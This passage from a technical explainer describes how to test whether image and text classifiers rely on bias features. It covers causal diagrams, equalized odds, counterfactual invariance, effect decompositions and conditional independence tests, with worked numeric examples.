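| Target feature present | 810 | 90 |
| Target feature absent (labeling errors) | 10 | 90 |
| "Yes" rate of the classifier | 0.89 | 0.50 |

Of the images without the bias feature, 100 have the target feature and 900 don't, so a small error rate among the 900 produces as many wrong positive labels as there are correct ones. Half of the images labeled positive in this group are therefore mislabeled, and the classifier correctly classifies most of those as negative. The resulting gap of 0.39 is almost twice the true gap of the second classifier, which does use the bias feature. Even if only 1% of labels were wrong, the gap would be about 0.07. Label errors have such a large effect because the target and bias features are strongly associated, which is also when people most want to run the test.

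More data doesn't make up for an imperfect label. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed it, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot the day felt left a correlation of 0.33. Temperature accounted for only 40% of the variation in those ratings. When the simulation was repeated 10,000 times, the link was still statistically significant after controlling for the ratings in 92% of the runs. False positives became more common as samples grew, because larger samples make the remaining association easier to detect. An audit of a million images with imperfect labels may therefore produce a tiny p-value for a feature that the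 classifier ignores.

These examples assume random errors. Annotators may also make more mistakes in one group than in another. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) raises this possibility for chest X-ray datasets, where doctors may have underdiagnosed some groups of patients. A classifier trained on such labels can learn to repeat the errors. To study this in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) relabeled a random 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative and trained disease classifiers on the result. They did this for eleven combinations of a medical dataset and a patient attribute, such as sex or age. They also measured how well a separate network could identify the group from the image. Its AUC ranged from 0.64 for sex in photographs of the retina to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays.

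Where that AUC was below 0.9, the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy on correctly labeled test images. The network could not easily tell the groups apart, so the correct labels in one group largely made up for the errors in the other. As the groups became easier to distinguish, accuracy fell further in the mislabeled group. Jones and Glocker attribute this to the network's ability to learn a separate rule for a group it can recognize, including the errors in that group's labels.

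Conditioning on labels of this kind can hide a classifier's dependence on the bias feature. Suppose annotators overlook mild cases in only one group, and a classifier learns to do the same. Its output always equals the label, so it satisfies equalized odds, even though it misses mild cases in that group and detects equally mild cases in the other.

### Whether the class causes the input or the input causes the class

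In the tasks discussed so far, the class or the condition behind it produces the image, as a disease affects how a scan looks. These tasks are called *anti-causal* because the classifier reasons from effect to cause. In other tasks, the input produces the label. For instance, the text of a product review influences how many readers vote it helpful. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) showed that the right test depends on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

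Veitch and colleagues start with a property that a designer wants, *counterfactual invariance* to B. A predictor has this property if its output for each example would have been the same had B taken any other value, with all else left as it was. This can't be tested directly, because nobody observes the same review written in two tones by the same person on the same occasion. They therefore derived conditions that an invariant predictor must satisfy in ordinary data.

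| How the data arise | Example | An invariant predictor's output is independent of B |
|---|---|---|
| The class causes the input | Predicting a film's star rating from a review, with the film's genre as B | within each class |
| The input causes the class, and a common cause links B to the class | Predicting helpful votes from a review, with the review's tone as B | over the whole dataset |
| The input causes the class, and selection links B to the class | The same task, in a dataset that includes reviews partly because of their tone and votes | within each class |

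The last row needs a further assumption, that the association is *purely spurious*. This means that once we know B and the part of the input that B doesn't affect, the rest of the input gives no further information about the class.

The rules for open and closed paths explain the table. Let T be the part of the input that B doesn't affect. In the anti-causal case, the path from B to T is B ← C → Y → T, and conditioning on Y closes it. When the input causes the class and a common cause links B to the class, the path is B ← C → Y ← T. Y is a collider on this path, so the path is already closed and conditioning on Y opens it. Selection on S, a common effect of B and Y, opens the path B → S ← Y ← T, and conditioning on Y closes it.

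An extreme example shows how holding the label fixed can mislead. Suppose that half of all reviews are about books, and that half of the reviews on any topic are well written. All book reviews are positive in tone and all others are negative. Readers vote a review helpful if it is well written or about a book. A classifier that uses only the quality of the writing predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so the raw comparison correctly shows no dependence on tone. Holding the label fixed creates a gap of 50 percentage points, because among reviews voted helpful, the classifier predicts "helpful" for only half of the positive ones but all of the negative ones. A negative review is voted helpful only if it is well written.

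Conditioning on the class label also affects how trained models behave. Veitch and colleagues used Amazon reviews to predict whether a product was clothing, an anti-causal task because the product shapes the text. During training, they penalized dependence between the model's output and the review's star rating, a proxy for tone. Compared with no penalty, penalizing this dependence within each class made the model less sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives, while penalizing it over the whole dataset made the model more sensitive.

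The severity example falls outside this scheme even though it is anti-causal. Age and severity are related among patients who all have melanoma, so they have a link that does not run through the class. Veitch and colleagues call such links the main limitation of their work and note that enforcing the test would then discard useful information. A classifier that uses only severity would be invariant to signs of age and still fail the test. Kavak and colleagues, who recommend the same condition for anti-causal tasks, let users exempt a useful intermediate variable such as severity from the list of bias features. This does not solve the problem if age stays on the list, because the classifier's outputs would still differ by age among patients with the same diagnosis.

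### Identical data from different causes

Even a large amount of data may not reveal which causal story is true. *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) gives an extreme hypothetical example involving a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In the example's dataset, a defendant's race, prior convictions and another demographic trait always take matching values. One classifier copies race, another copies convictions (which race influences in the paper's diagram), and a third copies the demographic trait (which race does not cause). All three have the same gap in false positive rates, the largest possible.

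Their example lacks overlap, so the failure is not surprising. Hardt and colleagues constructed a case in which the groups do overlap. A lender predicts whether applicants will repay, and there are two equally large groups, coded A = 1 and A = −1. The data could have arisen in either of these ways:

- **Group affects repayment, which shows in financial activity.** Applicants repay with probability 0.88 in one group and 0.12 in the other. Financial activity equals the outcome (1 or −1) plus random noise. The most accurate score is financial activity plus A, so it uses group membership directly.
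- **Group affects income, which determines the chance of repayment.** The most accurate score is income alone. Group membership adds nothing once income is known.

Hardt and colleagues chose the distributions so that group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both cases. Among applicants with the same outcome, the average score differs by 2 points between the groups, whether the score uses group membership or ignores it. Subtracting group membership, A, from the score makes it satisfy equalized odds. This removes the group from the score in the financial activity case but adds it in the income case, as an offset against income, which Hardt and colleagues call "corrective discrimination".

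If the auditor knew the target feature, the ambiguity would disappear. The original score still varies with the group when financial activity is held fixed, but not when income is held fixed. But the auditor cannot tell from the joint data which of these variables should be the target feature, and Hardt and colleagues show that recording all the candidate features does not help.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) generalized the example in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. They call a variable *resolving* if the protected attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. At Berkeley, for example, women had a lower overall admission rate than men, but they had applied to more competitive departments, and within departments their rate was slightly higher. Someone who considers the choice of department legitimate would treat it as resolving. They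 proved that no criterion based only on the joint distribution can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor depends on the protected attribute through a causal path that contains no resolving variable. The same is true of the most accurate predictor that satisfies equalized odds.

The theorem includes the qualifier "in general" because the two diagrams imply different independences, and under faithfulness (the assumption that effects don't cancel out) they could be distinguished from data. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that faithfulness often fails for predictors in particular. Training makes such cancellations quite likely, even though they would be improbable in nature. In the lender's financial activity case, for example, group membership directly affects repayment, so it would normally remain informative once the score is known. A score optimized for accuracy already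 contains that information, however, so the dependence that would distinguish the diagrams disappears.

Jones and colleagues show that this problem arises in practice with pairs of medical examples whose causal structures nobody could distinguish using the data alone. In one pair, the first example is breast cancer, which looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. The second is a disease that looks different in two regions because clinics refer patients at different stages. A model should probably use the difference between the sexes and ignore the region. Deciding this requires knowing how the clinics work and judging which differences are legitimate.

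### Audits of flagged cases

Many audits start from the classifier's positive answers because those are the cases someone followed up. A hospital may biopsy only the lesions that the software flags, so only those lesions have a reliable label. Every prediction in such a sample is "yes", so auditors have no differences in output to compare. Instead, they often ask how many of the flagged cases were correct, with and without the bias feature. That comparison conditions on the prediction Ŷ, which is an effect of the collider X.

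Return to the two classifiers from the previous section, now with correct labels. The first ignores the bias feature and the second uses it.

| Share of "yes" answers that are correct | With the bias feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier, original dataset | 99% | 50% |
| Second classifier, original dataset | 97% | 45% |
| First classifier, balanced test set | 90% | 90% |
| Second classifier, balanced test set | 76% | 88% |

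In the original dataset, the gap is 49 points for the classifier that ignores the bias feature and 51 points for the one that uses it. Almost all of each gap arises because the target feature rarely occurs without the bias feature. In the balanced test set, the two features are unrelated, but among images that the second classifier flags, the target feature is less common when the bias feature is present, because the bias feature can get an image flagged in place of the target feature. An auditor who knew that the test set was balanced could infer from this gap that the classifier uses the bias feature, but one who didn't know could not interpret the figures.

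Conditioning on the score can reverse the conclusion. In the lender's data, applicants with the same original score are equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to. This is not true of the corrected score. In the financial activity case, a test that holds the score fixed therefore passes the score that uses group membership and fails the one that ignores it. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when a dataset contains only selected cases, even tests of conditional independence can be invalid unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about the selection. The auditor can avoid this selection problem by also checking a random sample of unflagged cases.

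### Features that the label needs

Even with perfect labels and a complete sample, it is not always clear whether a feature correlated with the label is a bias feature. Joshi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of correlated features by how the true label would respond to a change in the text. A word's *probability of necessity* is the probability that the label would change if we replaced the word with another that fits the context. Its *probability of sufficiency* is the probability that putting the word into an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

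The word "Titanic" in a film review has low probabilities of necessity and sufficiency. It may accompany positive reviews because famous films attract praise, but swapping in another title normally doesn't change the sentiment. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity, since deleting it often reverses the meaning, but a low probability of sufficiency, since many sentences containing it are positive. Both measures are averages over contexts, so a word with low scores can still convey the sentiment in a particular sentence, as "Titanic" does in "on a similar level as Titanic".

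Any effect of the word "Titanic" on the output along B → X → Ŷ is unwanted, as with the background of a bird photo, so "bias pathway" means the same thing in both cases. For "not", the classifier should learn part of the effect, because the target feature is the meaning. The unwanted part is a shortcut, such as answering "negative" whenever "not" appears. "Bias pathway" applies only to this part, which is the effect that remains when the meaning stays the same. One could look for it by comparing "not good" with "bad".

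Such comparisons are hard to make cleanly, because preserving the meaning requires changing other words. Joshi and colleagues found a similar difficulty with word overlap in natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Pairs with high overlap are often labeled "follows", and changing the shared words often changes the label, so overlap resembles "not". They tested a language model, RoBERTa-large, on pairs with high overlap where the second sentence did not follow. It was right on 93.6% of such pairs from the ordinary test data but only 56.2% of those from a challenge set. The challenge set also contained constructions that were rare in training, such as certain passives, so the lower accuracy may be due to unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on overlap.

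Holding the label fixed treats the two kinds of word differently than counterfactual invariance does. A perfect sentiment classifier changes its answer when someone deletes "not", so it is not counterfactually invariant to the word. But its answers always equal the labels, so it satisfies equalized odds. Because a classifier can satisfy equalized odds while relying heavily, and properly, on "not", Veitch and colleagues could sensibly penalize dependence on negation within each class in natural language inference. The penalty raised accuracy in the worst-performing group with little loss overall.

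An imperfect classifier may also fail that test without taking a shortcut, because examples with and without the feature can differ in difficulty. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on pairs with high overlap, with every label equally common, so overlap gave no information about the label. The model still did poorly on pairs with low overlap, especially where the second sentence did follow from the first. Recognizing those pairs often requires world knowledge, such as knowing that northern Canada is cold, whereas the high-overlap pairs depended more on the meanings of individual words. When they repeated the experiment with an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks at the end of the sentence, the model performed about the same on examples with and without it.

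## How much of a model's output comes through each pathway?

Holding the target feature T fixed shows whether the bias feature B changes a classifier's output, but not how much of the classifier's apparent skill comes from B. A classifier that answers "yes" far more often when T is present looks good, but part of that gap may come from B, which usually accompanies T. Methods for dividing the gap among pathways come from fairness research, which studies how much each cause contributes to differences between groups in hiring or lending.

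The quantity to divide is the *total variation*:

TV = P(ŷ | t₁) − P(ŷ | t₀)

Here ŷ is the answer "yes", and t₁ and t₀ mean that the target feature is present or absent. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, note that other researchers call the total variation (TV) the parity gap. When the two classes are equally common, the accuracy is (1 + TV) / 2.

In the invented example with two classifiers, the one that uses both features outputs "yes" for 93% of images with the target feature and 12% of images without it. Its total variation is 0.93 − 0.12 = 0.81, and its accuracy is 90.5%. The classifier that doesn't use the bias feature has a total variation of 0.80 and an accuracy of 90%. Training for accuracy alone would therefore slightly favor the classifier that uses the bias feature.

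### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

*Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) splits the total variation into three parts. The *direct effect* does not pass through the other variables under study. The *indirect effect* passes through mediators, which are variables that the starting variable causes. The *spurious effect* runs along non-causal paths, such as those through a common cause. In an image classifier everything passes through the image X, so "direct" here means the target pathway T → X → Ŷ, which does not include B.

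Exact definitions require a notation for hypothetical outputs, or *counterfactuals*. Let ŷ(t₁) mean that the classifier would have answered "yes" if we had given the image the target feature and let everything that depends on it respond. Let ŷ(t₁, B(t₀)) mean the same, except that the bias feature keeps the value it would have had without the target feature. For example, we might turn a landbird into a waterbird but keep the landbird's background. The three effects are then:

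- direct: P(ŷ(t₁, B(t₀)) | t₀) − P(ŷ | t₀)
- indirect: P(ŷ(t₁) | t₀) − P(ŷ(t₁, B(t₀)) | t₀)
- spurious: P(ŷ | t₁) − P(ŷ(t₁) | t₀)

The t₀ after the bar means that we start from images without the target feature. The direct effect is the change in their "yes" rate when we add the target feature but keep the bias feature fixed. The indirect effect is the further change when the bias feature also changes in response. The spurious effect is the remaining difference between these altered images and images that already had the target feature. The three add up to the total variation because the intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds for any classifier and any causal diagram. Zhang and Bareinboim write the indirect and spurious effects for the reverse change, from t₁ to t₀, and subtract them, which gives the same result. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) applies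 the same three effects to text generation.

In the example, 10% of the images without the target feature have the bias feature. If we gave all these images the target feature and left the bias feature alone, the classifier that uses both would answer "yes" to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 77% of them. It answers "yes" to 12% of them as they are, so the direct effect is 0.77 − 0.12 = 0.65. The rest of the total effect, 0.93 − 0.77 = 0.16, comes through the bias feature. It equals the effect of the bias feature with the target feature held fixed (0.20) multiplied by the difference in how common the bias feature is with and without the target feature (0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8).

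The causal diagram determines what to call the 0.16:

| | A common cause links T and B | T causes B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Indirect effect | 0 | 0.16 |
| Spurious effect | 0.16 | 0 |

If a common cause links the target feature T and the bias feature B, adding T to an image doesn't change B. The 0.16 is then spurious, and setting T would change the "yes" rate by 0.65. If T causes B, as when a pneumothorax leads to a chest drain, changing T also changes B. The 0.16 is then an indirect effect, and setting T would change the "yes" rate by 0.81.

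Zhang and Bareinboim show how to compute the effects from ordinary data when the dataset records all the relevant common causes. With a single bias feature, their formulas reduce to

direct effect = Σ_b [P(ŷ | t₁, b) − P(ŷ | t₀, b)] · P(b | t₀)

part through B = Σ_b P(ŷ | t₁, b) · [P(b | t₁) − P(b | t₀)]

where Σ_b means the sum over values of the bias feature. The formulas are the same under both diagrams, so these data can't tell us which diagram is right.

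A gap can be entirely spurious. Zhang and Bareinboim imagine a company that hires all highly educated applicants and no others, in a society where education makes people less religious. Believers are then much less likely to be hired, but making an applicant religious would not change the decision. In a simulation of this case, the total variation was −1, while several established measures of religion's causal effect were at or near zero. Similarly, if a common cause links bird and scenery in the invented example, a bird classifier that uses only the scenery would have a total variation of 0.80, but changing the bird would never change its output.

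### When the two features interact

For the classifier just analyzed, the bias feature adds 20 percentage points to the "yes" rate whether or not the target feature is present. Other classifiers may respond to the bias feature only in some images. For example, a classifier could answer "yes" to 95% of images with both features, 55% of those with only the target feature, and 10% of those without the target feature, whether or not the bias feature is present. Its total variation is also 0.81, since 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.91 and 0.91 − 0.10 = 0.81.

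How much of this 0.81 difference comes through the bias feature B depends on which images we start from. If we add the target feature to images that lack it, their "yes" rate rises from 0.10 to 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.59. The direct effect is then 0.49, and the bias feature accounts for the other 0.32. If we remove the target feature from images that have it, the "yes" rate falls from 0.91 to 0.10. The direct effect is then 0.81, and the bias feature accounts for none of the difference. Zhang and Bareinboim prove both versions of the decomposition, and both are equally correct.

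When a common cause links the features, averaging over the whole dataset gives yet another answer. Plečko and Bareinboim, in *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023), separate the total variation into the effect of an intervention on everyone and a spurious remainder:

TV = [P(ŷ | do(t₁)) − P(ŷ | do(t₀))] + [P(ŷ | t₁) − P(ŷ | do(t₁))] − [P(ŷ | t₀) − P(ŷ | do(t₀))]

Half of all images in the example have the bias feature, so setting T = 1 everywhere would give a "yes" rate of 0.75, and setting T = 0 would give 0.10. The split is then 0.65 and 0.16.

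| Images used as the reference | Through the target feature alone | Through the bias feature |
|---|---|---|
| Those without the target feature | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Those with the target feature | 0.81 | 0 |
| The whole dataset | 0.65 | 0.16 |

For the classifier without an interaction, every row would contain 0.65 and 0.16. Zhang and Bareinboim show that the effects in linear models always add up this way. If the features interact, however, anyone who claims that "40% of the gap comes from the background" needs to specify which images served as the reference.

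*Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (Plečko, 2024) proposes reporting the interaction separately. In the example, we measure both effects from the images without the target feature. Adding the target feature alone contributes 0.49. The change in B alone contributes 0, because B has no effect without the target feature. The remaining 0.32 is the interaction, which is how much larger the direct effect is among images with the target feature (0.81) than among those without it (0.49). Plečko suggests testing whether this term differs from zero and using the simpler decomposition if there is no clear difference.

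Interactions are likely in trained classifiers. If a bird is unmistakable, the probability of "waterbird" may already be near 100%, leaving the background little room to raise it. The same background could have a large effect when the bird is blurred. Interactions also depend on the measurement scale, because features whose effects add up in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a "yes") generally interact when we measure probabilities. Plečko gives a version of the decomposition for each scale.

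### The Standard Anti-Causal Model

Kavak and colleagues adapt the decomposition to classifiers in anti-causal tasks. Their *Standard Anti-Causal Model* has five kinds of variable:

- Y, the target, which serves as both the recorded label and the target feature
- Z, the variables on open non-causal paths between Y and the input, including common causes and variables that selection has linked to Y
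- W, the mediators, which Y causes and which also affect the input
- X, the input
- Ŷ, the prediction of a fixed, trained model

The part of the effect that should remain runs along Y → X → Ŷ. Kavak and colleagues call it the *counterfactually stable effect*, because "direct" would be misleading for a path that goes through X. It is the change in the prediction when we change the target from y₀ to y₁ but keep the mediators at the values they would have had under y₀. The total variation is again the sum of the stable, indirect and spurious effects.

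They compute the stable and indirect effects separately for each combination of Y, W and Z before averaging. This is stricter than using only the overall average, in which positive effects in some images could cancel negative ones in others. They call a predictor *causally stable* if the spurious effect is zero and the indirect effect is zero for every combination.

The main theorem is that if Ŷ ⊥ (W, Z) | Y, the predictor is causally stable. This condition is equalized odds applied to all the bias variables together. Taking them together matters because a classifier might respond only to whether two bias features match, and its predictions could then be independent of each feature separately but not of the pair.

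The proof for the indirect effect compares two hypothetical predictions. The target is y₁ in both, but the mediators take the values they would have under y₀ in one and under y₁ in the other.

1. Write each probability as a sum over the mediators' possible values w. Each term is the probability that the mediators take the value w, multiplied by the probability of ŷ if we set the target to y₁ and the mediators to w.
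2. Replace the second factor with the observed probability P(ŷ | y₁, w, z).
3. By the independence condition, this equals P(ŷ | y₁), which is the same for every w and z, so it can move outside the sum.
4. What remains in each sum is the probabilities of all the mediators' possible values, which add up to 1. Both hypothetical predictions therefore have probability P(ŷ | y₁), and their difference is zero.

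The spurious effect, Σ_z P(ŷ | y₁, z) · [P(z | y₁) − P(z | y₀)], is zero for the same reason. Under the condition, the first factor equals P(ŷ | y₁) for every z, and the bracketed differences sum to 1 − 1 = 0.

Step 2 depends on the causal assumptions. Among cases with the same Z, whatever else shapes the image must be unrelated to whatever else determines the target and the mediators. In the earlier example of the hospital with more drains and an older X-ray machine, Z has to include the hospital. Step 2 also requires overlap.

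The published proof also assumes that the mediators' hypothetical values are independent of their actual values once Z is known. This assumption usually fails, because in an image whose target is already y₀, the mediators' values under y₀ are their actual values. The theorem still holds without it, because the probabilities in step 4 add up to 1 whether or not they depend on the actual values.

Causal stability concerns probabilities, not single images. The earlier classifier, whose responses to water cancel out between left-facing and right-facing birds, satisfies the independence condition and so counts as stable, even though the background affects its output for every bird. It is not counterfactually invariant in Veitch and colleagues' sense, because that property must hold for each example. The independence condition is therefore sufficient for causal stability, but necessary and not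 sufficient for counterfactual invariance.

### Stable but useless predictors

A predictor that gives the same answer to every image satisfies the independence condition and is causally stable. Kavak and colleagues acknowledge this, and answer that training should maximize the likelihood of the correct labels subject to the condition. Once the indirect and spurious effects are zero, the stable effect is all that remains:

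stable effect = P(ŷ | y₁) − P(ŷ | y₀)

They prove that this difference is the same for every combination of W and Z. A constant predictor has a difference of zero. Maximizing likelihood favors a high true positive rate and a low false positive rate, and therefore a large difference. They also state as a theorem that a maximum-likelihood predictor satisfying the condition maximizes the stable effect. That is too strong as a general claim, because likelihood rewards accurate probabilities, and the predictor with the most accurate probabilities may not have the largest difference between classes. But the argument explains why training for accuracy would avoid a constant predictor whenever the image contains usable information about the target.

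Kavak and colleagues also measured the two pathways separately, using synthetic images of simple shapes. The target was a shape's vertical position and the bias feature was its horizontal position. Because they controlled how the images were made, they could move a shape in one direction without changing anything else. They compared four networks, each trained with a different method for reducing dependence on the bias feature.

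| Training method | Average change in the prediction when the bias feature changes | R² when the target changes |
|---|---|---|
| sDISCO (the paper's own) | 0.058 | 0.72 |
| HSCIC | 0.064 | 0.60 |
| CIRCE | 0.064 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial | 0.084 | 0.48 |

Compared with the target's standard deviation of 0.2, all four networks responded fairly weakly to horizontal position. R² measures how well the predictions followed the target when the shape moved vertically, with 1 being perfect. The first three networks were about equally insensitive to the bias feature, but HSCIC and CIRCE lost more information about the target. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't separate sensitivity to the bias feature from loss of information about the target.

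### Mediators, common causes and exceptions

The independence condition is the same for W and Z, so Kavak and colleagues combine them into a single set of bias features B and require Ŷ ⊥ B | Y, without distinguishing mediators from common causes. In the invented example, an engineer can therefore aim to remove the 0.16 without knowing whether it is indirect or spurious. In their version of Waterbirds, the background is a mediator. The proportions are the same as in the invented example, with equally common classes and a matching background for 90% of the birds.

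Their exception for useful mediators, such as the severity of a disease, makes the distinction between mediators and common causes matter again, because they offer no similar exception for common causes. To use the exception, a user has to know that the target causes the variable, and also judge that the variable's relation to the target will hold wherever the classifier is used. No independence test can establish that the relation will hold.

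The guarantee covers only the bias features on the list. In another experiment with synthetic shapes, networks classified shapes as large or small, and horizontal and vertical position were both bias features. A network trained against both became almost insensitive to them. A network trained against only horizontal position became less sensitive to both than an ordinary network, but some dependence remained.

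### Disparities inherited from the world and added by the predictor

Fairness research usually starts from an attribute that should not affect the decision, which here corresponds to the bias feature, B. The same decomposition applies to the gap across B. For the classifier that uses both features, this raw gap is 0.72, of which 0.20 is the effect of B along the bias pathway and 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 comes through the target feature.

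The true classes also have a gap of 0.80, because the target feature is present in 90% of images with the bias feature and 10% of those without it. The classifier passes on only 0.52 of this gap, because it sometimes misses the target feature, and it adds 0.20 along a pathway that has no effect on the true class. Its total gap is still smaller than the true one, so comparing only the totals would suggest that the classifier reduces the disparity and would hide the 0.20 it adds.

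Effects along different pathways can also cancel. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, the direct and indirect effects were each about 0.8 in size but worked in opposite directions, so the total variation was only 0.009. Plečko and Bareinboim prove in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that forcing the total variation to zero during training is almost never enough to remove the effects along the separate paths.

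Effects through different pathways can also cancel out among cases with the same true outcome. In *Equality of Opportunity in Classification*, Zhang and Bareinboim divide a gap in error rates into direct, indirect and spurious parts. A similar division applies to average scores from the invented melanoma classifier, which subtracts 0.12 from every older patient's score. Among patients with melanoma, older patients have more severe lesions, which raises their average score by 0.12 and cancels the direct effect of age, so the two age groups have the same average score.

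Turning scores into decisions can change a disparity again. If the clinic flags every score above 0.7, it flags 80% of the older patients with melanoma and 40% of the younger ones, even though the melanoma classifier gives both groups the same average score. Any threshold would flag equal shares of the two groups if their whole score distributions were the same.

In *Mind the Gap*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) give an extreme example. A company used to hire 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants, and its new scoring system uses only an applicant's sex. The best possible scores are 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. If the company hires everyone with a score of at least 0.5, it hires all the men and none of the women. The disparity grows from 2 to 100 percentage points, even though the scores are perfectly accurate probabilities.

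They define the *margin complement* as the decision (1 or 0) minus the score, which is +0.49 for each man and −0.49 for each woman. Under their causal assumptions, the best possible score has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects as the true outcome, so any further disparity in the decisions comes from the margin complement. They calculate this contribution for each pathway.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of the women and 60% of the men have a PhD. The chance of being hired is 0.10 for a woman without a PhD and 0.70 for a woman with one, and 0.05 higher for a man in each case. The overall gap between men and women is 0.11, with a direct effect of 0.05 and an indirect effect of 0.06 through the PhD. If the company instead applies a threshold of 0.5, it hires everyone with a PhD and nobody else. This removes the direct effect and raises the indirect one from 0.06 to 0.10,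 while the overall gap only falls from 0.11 to 0.10.

An ordinary classifier replaces only the mechanism that produces the outcome, while the backgrounds and birds in its input come from the world. A generative model also determines which backgrounds appear with which birds. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) extends the decomposition to such models. For example, a language model that describes people's incomes might exaggerate the income difference between men and women in the same occupation, exaggerate how often men and women work in different occupations, or misrepresent how sex is associated with age.

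To separate these errors, Plečko starts with the real-world mechanisms and replaces them with the model's in three steps. The first step replaces the mechanism for the outcome, the second replaces the one for the mediators, and the third replaces the one for the attribute and its common causes. The changes in the direct, indirect and spurious effects at each step give nine terms, which together account for the difference between the model's disparity and the world's. For an ordinary classifier, the six terms from the last two steps are zero. The paper applies the method to language models' portrayals of racial differences in substance abuse and chronic disease, and of income differences between the sexes. As with the interaction between T and B, the amount assigned to each step can depend on the order of replacement.

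## How is reliance on a bias feature tested, and what have the tests found?

An audit of whether Ŷ ⊥ B | Y holds for a trained classifier has four steps:

1. Choose the features to test, and add some control features that the classifier has no reason to use.
2. On images that played no part in training, record each feature, the label and the output. A score is better than a chosen class, because a feature can change the score without changing the class.
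3. Test whether the feature and the output are dependent among images with the same label.
4. Correct for the number of tests.

Choosing which features to test takes outside knowledge. Reimers and colleagues suggest looking for candidates in saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an output, but no group of pixels corresponds to a patient's age or a lesion's asymmetry. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, rank a dataset's recorded attributes by how much information each carries about the label (utility) and how easily a network can recover it from the image (detectability). They applied this to the 25,331 training images of the ISIC 2019 skin-lesion competition. The year of collection and the original height and width of the image ranked highest, probably because they identify the camera or the clinic. Age had a lower utility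 (0.035, against about 0.05 for the top three), and sex and skin color carried almost no information about malignancy (0.003 and 0.000). The ranking identifies attributes a classifier could exploit, but it does not test whether a trained classifier uses them.

The correction matters because audits often involve dozens of tests. At a significance level of 0.05, an audit of 80 features that the classifier doesn't use would flag four of them on average. The simplest correction divides the level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.0006. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position k where the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and flags every feature up to that position. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the flagged features are false positives on average.

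### Four tests and what each can miss

*Partial correlation* measures the straight-line relation between a feature and the classifier's output after removing the effect of the class. In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) subtract the class average from each image's feature value and from its output, then compute r² between the two sets of differences. To estimate how large r² could be by chance, they shuffle the differences 1,000 times so that features and outputs no longer match, and recompute r² each time. The dependence is significant at the 1% level if the real r² exceeds 99% of the shuffled ones. A thousand shuffles can't produce a p-value much below 0.001, so a strict correction for many tests requires more shuffles.

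Partial correlation misses curved relations, such as higher scores for middle-aged patients than for the young and the old. It can also miss a feature that makes images harder to classify. Such a feature lowers the scores of positive cases and raises those of negative cases, and the two effects can cancel out when the classes are analyzed together.

The *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) compares pairs of images. For images i and j, the number Kᵢⱼ = exp(−(bᵢ − bⱼ)² / 2σ²) is close to 1 if their feature values are similar and close to 0 if they are far apart. Lᵢⱼ is the same quantity for the outputs. After centering both tables so that every row and column averages zero, the criterion for m images is

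HSIC = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / (m − 1)²

This measure is large when images with similar feature values also have similar outputs, whatever the shape of the relation. The result depends on the width σ, and a poor choice can hide a dependence. The tables' size grows with the square of the number of images, so Reimers and colleagues used a random sample of 1,000. The smaller sample makes weak dependence harder to detect.

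Their version of HSIC can also produce false positives because it pools differences from the class average across all classes. Suppose that the feature and the score both vary widely among melanomas and hardly at all among benign lesions. Even if they are unrelated within each class, large differences in one will tend to accompany large differences in the other, and HSIC can detect this pattern. Shuffling within each class solves the problem because the shuffled data keep each class's spread. *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence* (Penzel, Reimers and colleagues, 2022) does this with a conditional version of HSIC. Within-class shuffling gives valid p-values for any distribution, provided that the images are independent and the label takes only a few values. No such guarantee exists when the variable held fixed is continuous, such as tumor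 thickness.

The *fast conditional independence test* (FCIT) uses decision trees, which make predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions. It checks whether the trees predict the output better from the label and the feature together than from the label alone. Tests of this kind often detect changes in the output's average but not in its spread.

The *randomized conditional correlation test* (RCOT) applies a few randomly chosen wave functions to the feature, the output and the label. It then removes the part of the transformed feature and output that the transformed label can predict, and tests whether the remainders are correlated. The test is fast and can detect curved relations, but may miss a dependence that doesn't show up in the few functions it draws. Its p-values normally rely on a large-sample approximation.

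Simnacher, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Nonparametric Conditional Independence Tests for Images*, compared several tests on data where they knew the right answer. They used real brain scans and patient attributes, such as age and head size, and generated an artificial outcome that either did or didn't depend on the scan once the attributes were known. RCOT gave too many false positives in samples of up to about 1,100 but performed best in larger ones. FCIT gave few false positives but rarely detected a real dependence. Both tests may do better in an audit with a single class label, which is an easier problem.

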